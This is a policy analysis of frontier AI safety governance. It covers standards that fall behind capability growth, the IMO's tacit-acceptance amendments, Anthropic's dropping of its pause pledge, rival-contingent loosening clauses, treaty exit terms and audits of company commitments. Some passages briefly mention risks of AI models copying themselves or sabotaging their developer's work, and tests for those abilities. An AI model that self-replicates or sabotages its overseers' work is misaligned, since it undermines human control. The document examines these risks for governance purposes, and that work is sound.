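The lag does the most harm to standards that are tied to a fixed level of capability. Suppose a committee had decided in May 2023 to require extra safety checks for any model that could manage 40-minute tasks, when the best model could manage five-minute ones. Models would have crossed this threshold after three doublings, which takes 18 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one. By July 2026, the best model could have managed tasks 10 times as long as the threshold at the slower rate, or 57 times as long at the faster one. Many ordinary models would be over the threshold too, so the standard would no longer single out the ones that deserved extra attention.

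To keep the threshold above the best model until July 2026, the committee would have had to set it at least 80 times beyond anything it could test. If the standard had then gone five years before its first review, as ISO/IEC rules allow, it would have needed a margin of about 80,000 times, even at the slower rate. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

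A threshold lasts longer if it describes a danger rather than how a model compares with others. For example, a model that enables a novice to make a biological weapon will be as concerning in 2030 as it was in 2023. The test for that ability becomes outdated sooner, as a set of typed questions does once models can run laboratory work. A committee could therefore keep the threshold for many years and replace the test every few months.

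The lag is much less of a problem for EN 18286 because the standard prescribes a management process. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life cycle. A rule that a company must plan its tests, record the results and assign someone to fix any faults applies equally well to a model from 2023 and one from 2026. The standard also covers uses such as hiring software, for which the capability of the best models matters less.

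Standards that are durable in this way often lack depth, because a company can follow the process with a weak test of its own choosing. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, by contrast, calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. A draft that meets these criteria will usually have to name specific methods and measurements, which are the parts most likely to go out of date. Of the standards still in development, the one on cybersecurity probably faces the greatest risk of this, because AI is changing the methods of attack.

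### Letting silence count as consent

One remedy is to separate out the parts of a standard that age quickly and make them easier to change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has done this for decades. Its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, covers matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and ship construction.

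Under the 1960 version of the treaty, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Many governments had no objection but took years to reply. The 1974 version reversed the default for most of the technical rules, a procedure known as tacit acceptance:

1. The IMO's safety committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the treaty members present and voting.
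2. Governments then have a fixed period in which to object. It is normally two years, but the committee can shorten it to no less than one year.
3. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of the members object, or members whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. It takes effect six months later for every member that did not object.

Suppose a treaty has 150 members. Within two years, 70 of them accept an amendment, 10 object and 70 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, because it needed 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, the same responses would pass it, because blocking it takes 51 objections (or fewer, if the objectors own half the world's shipping).

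The procedure has worked quickly after disasters. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving a Belgian port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The IMO adopted new safety rules for such ferries in April 1988, and they took effect 18 months later, in October 1989.

For AI, 18 months is still a long time, as a comparison of several procedures shows.

| Procedure | Months | Growth, doubling every 6 months | Growth, doubling every 4.3 months |
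|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, from request to adoption | 38 | 80-fold | 460-fold |
| IMO amendment with the normal objection period | 30 | 32-fold | 126-fold |
| IMO amendment with a one-year objection period | 18 | 8-fold | 18-fold |
| EU Code of Practice, from first meeting to final text | 9.3 | 2.9-fold | 4.5-fold |
| EU delegated act, standard objection period | 3 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

The figures for the IMO and for delegated acts leave out the time needed to write the text, so both procedures take longer in total than those figures. The Commission uses delegated acts to change certain details of a law. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. This procedure is close to tacit acceptance, and the Commission can use it to update the threshold above which the Act presumes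 that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

An AI safety body could combine these ideas by putting lasting duties, such as testing for biological risks before release, in the main text and the list of approved tests in an annex. A technical committee could replace a test unless a third of the members objected within three months. It would also help to adapt the IMO's tonnage rule, perhaps with each member's share of frontier AI development in place of tonnage. That would let essential members jointly block a change they would refuse to follow anyway, without letting a single slow or reluctant member do so.

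Frequent changes also cause problems, since companies need time to adapt. Partly for this reason, the IMO now tries to bring most amendments to its safety treaty into force only once every four years. That schedule may suit ships, which last for decades, but not AI models that developers replace within months. Adopting a new test also costs an AI company much less than rebuilding a hull costs a shipowner.

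Tacit acceptance also can't produce agreement where there is none, because members have to adopt the amendment first. In October 2025, IMO members were due to vote on rules that would price ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed the rules, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so the period in which silence would have counted as consent did not begin.

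## Why do companies loosen commitments as AI advances?

A company that writes its own safety standard can change it without asking a committee. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026, which is less time than CEN and CENELEC needed for a single standard. Quick revision keeps tests up to date, but it also makes it easy to drop a promise that has become hard to keep. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

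Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its reasons for loosening its commitments are relevant to them too.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic had to make such a model hard to steal before training it. Before releasing it, the company had to show that expert testers could not get seriously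 dangerous help from it. If a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would stop training or delay the release until the safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic meant its tests to give early warning. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the warning level so that a model would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just below the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

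Rivals' actions had almost no bearing on Anthropic's commitment to pause. A footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for Anthropic's own, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

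In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many people still read them as firm.

### What Anthropic promises now

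Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

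Anthropic explained this as a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of safety goals, which it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. It did not lower any safeguard already in use.

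Some promises to delay survive in an appendix on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
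- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a delay in the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The second condition must hold for "all" close rivals, so a single exception defeats it, and each additional rival makes it harder to meet. Companies can also go ahead when they are uncertain, because both promises to delay require strong or clear evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which is rarely available.

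Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. The other changes tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing its directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

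### Rivals, unclear thresholds and safeguards out of reach

Anthropic's documents and its employees' accounts point to three pressures. Restraint puts a company at a greater disadvantage as its rivals advance, thresholds turn out to be ambiguous when models approach them, and a company may be unable to implement the next level's safeguards alone.

Ambiguity about risk is the best-documented reason companies loosen commitments. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

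The threshold for automated AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the existing threshold, but called this "increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold, and it redefined the new one in April and again in July. The July version is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. The threshold isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much of the work they do.

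When ambiguity was the only problem, though, Anthropic was able to take extra precautions instead of loosening its commitments. In May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the biological threshold, it turned on the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests. When it became unsure about automated research, it published a report on the risk that its model might sabotage the company's work.

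Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally understood the next level to mean protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or focusing on security so completely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years.

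Anthropic's public evidence that its safety requirements were out of reach is weaker than it looks. The company cited the research organisation RAND's view that "Security Level 5" is currently impossible. But the standard in the industry column of Anthropic's own policy is roughly Level 4, even at the highest thresholds. Anthropic had also left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so outsiders can't check whether their requirements could have been met.

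Competition explains why Anthropic dropped the promise instead of waiting when a safeguard was out of reach. The appendix supports this, since Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But no particular rival release seems to have forced the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it happened, and describes it as mainly a correction of design flaws.

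The most likely explanation is that Anthropic loosened its commitments both because the safeguards were out of reach and because competition was close, while ambiguity made it harder to persuade anyone else to slow down. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and its staff, who have an interest in making the decision look reasonable.

### Was it better to drop the promise than to keep it?

Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind less careful developers. It could have kept the promise but used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They prefer the third option, although their first reaction was negative and they still worry that the change makes Anthropic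 more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Karnofsky adds that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a ruinous pause, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made any unreasonable calls, but he expects more honest reports from a company that can admit a danger without having to shut down. He also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of blocking dangerous requests led many departments to work together, while the goals for the next level were so daunting that they produced little urgency.

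Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues against the change because people relied on the old commitments and breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. The public anger that followed was also the only penalty for breaking them. If companies treat that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, nothing enforces the ones that remain.

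Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments, which seemed firm, to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the company had made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

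Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should answer for having made the promise.

The two sides differ most over how rivals would respond to a pause. In one of the racing models described earlier, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower approach makes its competitors slow down too. Karnofsky expects the opposite, because some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. There is no direct evidence for either view, since Anthropic never paused. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but publishing a framework is easier than pausing, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have copied a pause.

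Anthropic was probably right to admit that it would not keep the promise. But a standard that depends on others believing a company will show restraint can't rely on a promise the company may withdraw just before keeping it would require a sacrifice.

### When one company's release loosens another's rules

Clauses that let a company relax its commitments when a rival is careless predate Anthropic's rewrite. METR suggested one when it promoted safety frameworks in 2023, and Karnofsky quotes it. The clause would let a developer continue if others' models posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

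OpenAI and Google DeepMind included versions of the idea in their 2025 frameworks.

| Framework | When the company may loosen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
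| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay stricter than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No exception needed, because the strictest measures are only recommendations | If rivals' risks play a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report |

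OpenAI's clause has the strongest conditions, but even these would allow safeguards to weaken across companies. Suppose four companies each receive 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, and each company's safeguards let one through. One of the companies then releases a model with weaker safeguards that let ten through, which raises the total from 4 to 13. The other three may now loosen their safeguards as long as they stay stricter than that rival, so they could each let nine through, which would raise the total to 37.

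After the careless release, the first company to loosen its commitments raises the total risk from 13 to 21, an increase of 62 percent. The second also adds 8, raising the total by 38 percent to 29, and the third adds another 8, raising it by 28 percent to 37. Each company finds it easier than the one before to argue that it is adding little to the existing risk. The final total is nearly three times the risk from the careless release alone.

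Defenders of such clauses can reply that criminals would all use the careless company's model anyway. If so, the other companies' safeguards would make little difference while that model was available. But once the careless company fixed it, the danger would end only if the others had kept their safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 wording had a further weakness, because it allowed loosening when a rival was only "about to" pass a threshold. Two companies that each expected the other to move first could both have loosened, even if neither had released anything dangerous. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others were lax, whereas under the 2026 version it starts lower and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach, all of them could keep weaker safeguards while waiting for the others to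 add more.

### Writing the exit in advance

Treaties also let parties out of their commitments, but usually require more steps. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an imagined treaty between China and the members of NATO might end. The treaty caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Meeting its "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting its "termination condition" ends the treaty.

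Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its goal would be achieved and the treaty could end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. Several allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events", with a few months' notice. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members don't recognise its withdrawal.

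Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better guide but harder to agree on. No condition gets the top grade for both accuracy and verifiability, and Anthropic had the same difficulty with its thresholds.

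Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what would make it safe to raise the cap. If the parties can't agree on its proposals by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound when an outsider finished building one and caught up.

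One weakness is that the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue. A government can end the limits by rejecting every proposed condition for five years and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of members might be enough, which would help if that government were not in the subset.

A notice period would improve company frameworks too. Anthropic's rules only require it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Had the rules required four months' notice, rivals and governments would have heard about version 3.0 in October 2025 and could have responded before the promise lapsed. Notice would let parties learn of a breach before it happens, rather than only afterward as in the repeated game described earlier.

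### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. If they are right, the obvious remedy is a rule for all companies. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning required.

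Later that year, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

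Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes a proposed law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

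David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry that shapes regulation to suit itself, often by imposing costs that only large companies can bear. Some of Amodei's measures could have this effect. If assessments and testing cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 percent for one with $100 million. The effect on small developers depends largely on whether the law exempts them, as Anthropic recommends in its policy.

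The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because it would hurt the leading companies most. A company with the strongest model could not use it in its own research while others caught up. The wait could also help developers in countries without such a law. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, American companies would lose six to nine months over three generations, which is most or all of that lead. An American law could solve the problem Anthropic described for American companies but recreate it between countries, unless China accepted a similar rule.

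## Have companies kept the safety commitments they signed?

Outsiders can see when a company openly rewrites its safety policy, but they have more trouble finding out whether it keeps its existing promises. Researchers have closely examined two sets of voluntary commitments, the ones companies made to the White House from July 2023 and the ones they made at Seoul in May 2024. Most companies kept the easiest promises, but there is little public evidence about the more demanding ones.

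### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited all 16. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, covers its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

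The average score was 53 percent (54 in one version's abstract). OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have good reason to keep some practices secret, especially how they protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

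Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues report 17 percent in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed scores average 23 percent, with 10 at zero. The figures differ only because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, most companies said nothing useful about how they guard their weights.

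The average score for the commitment on outside reporting was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. A lack of public information is stronger evidence here because a bug bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a zero probably does mean that the company had no suitable programme.

The scores can also be too generous. A company gets a point for describing a practice, even if it doesn't follow that practice. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

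### Do members of the Frontier Model Forum behave better?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members have agreed to share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks.

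Members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. No member scored below 67 percent, and no other company scored above 53. The detailed scores give these averages for each commitment:

| Commitment | Six members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 88% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
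| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 10% |

This gap is partly circular, because Forum membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information on risks. But removing all four information-sharing indicators only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 32.

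Signing early does not explain the scores well either. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but six of the first seven were also the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, much like the later signatories. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests signing early was not enough for a high score.

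Company size doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple and Nvidia, two of the world's most valuable companies, scored 13 and 50 percent, while Anthropic and OpenAI, both far smaller, scored at least 80 percent.

The commitments also suited some companies better than others. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, with existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as the benchmark. The commitment to strengthen security around model weights made much less sense for companies that, according to Wang and colleagues, largely don't develop models. The researchers suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

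This probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI also trained their own models, yet scored only 37 to 43 percent. A poor fit also sometimes helped companies outside the Forum, such as when they received points for marking audio and images that they did not produce. Without the four indicators on marking content, the gap widens to 37 points.

Membership may have helped, since the Forum gives companies advice and a place to exchange information. But Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the audit's evidence ended, and both already scored well above every non-member. More likely, companies that already had frontier models and staff working on their dangers founded or joined the Forum. Separating the two effects would require scores from before and after a company joined, but this audit covers a single date.

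### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. METR (2025) had counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, and the number was still 12 that December.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* divides the 20 signatories as follows:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
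|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting these two would raise the share of signatories that kept the commitment from 60 percent to 70 percent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) excludes them and concludes that eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

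The number of companies with published frameworks has probably changed little since then. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published one, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The index does not cover the other four companies that had published nothing. So the total was still below 20 in June 2026, when the index stopped collecting evidence, and most likely close to 12.

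A company that hasn't published a framework may still have one, and Mistral is a possible example. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give regulators a framework. If Mistral has such a model, regulators may hold a framework that the public can't see, which would satisfy the Code but not the promise made at Seoul.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so we can no longer judge whether the largest American companies keep a voluntary promise by whether they publish one. The record up to the end of 2025 is a better guide to what the promise achieved alone. Even that record can't show how many companies would have published without the promise, since three of the 12 had already done so before Seoul.

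Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024, one of which was to assess the safety of models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks without publishing the results. As with the White House commitments, a company may have kept its promise to test without publishing the evidence outsiders would need to confirm it.

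### What the twelve frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is little evidence that it is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scores the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible.

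The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent. These scores apply to the documents as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each of the 65 criteria. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The combined score can exceed that of any single framework because different frameworks are strong on different criteria.

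| Part of the framework | Median | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow most easily from other industries. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

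A score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company kept 18 percent of its promises. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to match the risk management of nuclear power stations, which is much more mature than that of AI. Stelling and colleagues also score what the documents contain, not what companies do, so a careful company with a thin document would score worse than a reckless company with a thorough one.

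The scores do show that outsiders can predict little about a company's conduct from its published framework. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would make it hard to show that they had broken a commitment. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Cohere passed the Seoul deadline test with a framework that scored 8 percent. A company that published nothing failed the test, but it may handle a dangerous model in much the same way.

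### The grades in July 2026

The newest broad assessment is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

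Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of the decline.

These grades measure safety practice in general, so they are only indirect evidence of whether companies kept particular promises. They also depend partly on how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders more evidence, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the approach does not suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag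 On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The index offers only mixed evidence that membership in the Frontier Model Forum helps. The four members it graded took the top four places, as in the White House audit. But in December 2025, more than 18 months after Meta joined, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) grouped Meta with the companies lagging behind, so membership had not brought it up to the founders' level.

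The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause unilaterally. A company that weakens a pledge before having to act on it hasn't technically broken it, so an audit against the new text could find full compliance.

### What does a high compliance rate prove?

Scholars of international law have debated compliance for decades. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They therefore prefer clearer rules, better reporting and practical help to punishment.

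*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little beyond what states would have done anyway. If so, high compliance without penalties is almost no evidence that states would keep a demanding agreement, where they have more to gain by cheating.

The six-developer model helps show when this argument works. Each developer's restraint cost it 5 and gave everyone 2, and the standard held if the discount factor was at least 0.3. Suppose a stricter standard doubles the benefit to 4. If the cost also doubles, to 10, the minimum discount factor stays at 0.3, because a developer that breaks the standard gains twice as much at first but loses twice as much once cooperation ends. If the cost rises to 12, the minimum becomes 0.4. Stricter standards are harder to sustain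 when costs rise faster than benefits. Costs are likely to rise faster in safety testing, because each extra week costs at least as much as the last and tends to find fewer new faults.

Several findings about AI companies fit this view. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to do. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum for sharing standards, because each belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies kept their Seoul promise to publish a document better than they kept to anything in the documents, and four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, the commitments that could have hurt them most.

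Laws may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills up to June 2026, found that modest rules close to existing industry practice had become law, while the strictest proposals had failed. High compliance with the modest laws would not be surprising, but a law can still stop a company from dropping a practice it already follows.

Other findings fit Chayes and Chayes better. The two scorers in the White House audit initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. Companies also read the text differently from the auditors. Meta, for example, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information, while the auditors gave credit only for information that was not already public. Some signatories lacked the kind of business that a commitment assumed.

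SaferAI's scores help distinguish companies that won't adopt a safety practice from those that can't. When one company has adopted a practice, its rivals can't easily argue that it is impossible. The 55-point gap in governance is therefore hard to blame on limited capacity, especially for large companies that already employ auditors. In risk analysis, even a company that copied every best practice would score only 39 percent, so the necessary methods may not exist yet.

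Lack of capacity is a weak excuse for not publishing a framework, since Magic, a small start-up, published one while some larger companies did not. The companies that didn't publish may have had other reasons, such as doubting that their models were dangerous enough to need a framework, but they had signed a promise to publish one.

Vague wording is more suspect when a company writes the promise that binds it. Negotiators may leave a treaty vague because they can't foresee every case or agree on the wording. A company that writes "may consider" in its own framework doesn't need other parties to agree to the wording. It may be unsure which response will be right, but the vague wording also allows it to do nothing and still keep its promise.

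The evidence on the leading developers fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom better. These companies have the staff and money to do more, yet they loosened their most demanding promises. Chayes and Chayes explain more about the smaller signatories and the companies whose commitments were designed for a different kind of business. Clearer wording and practical help could raise those companies' scores, but would give a leading developer little reason to hold back a profitable model.

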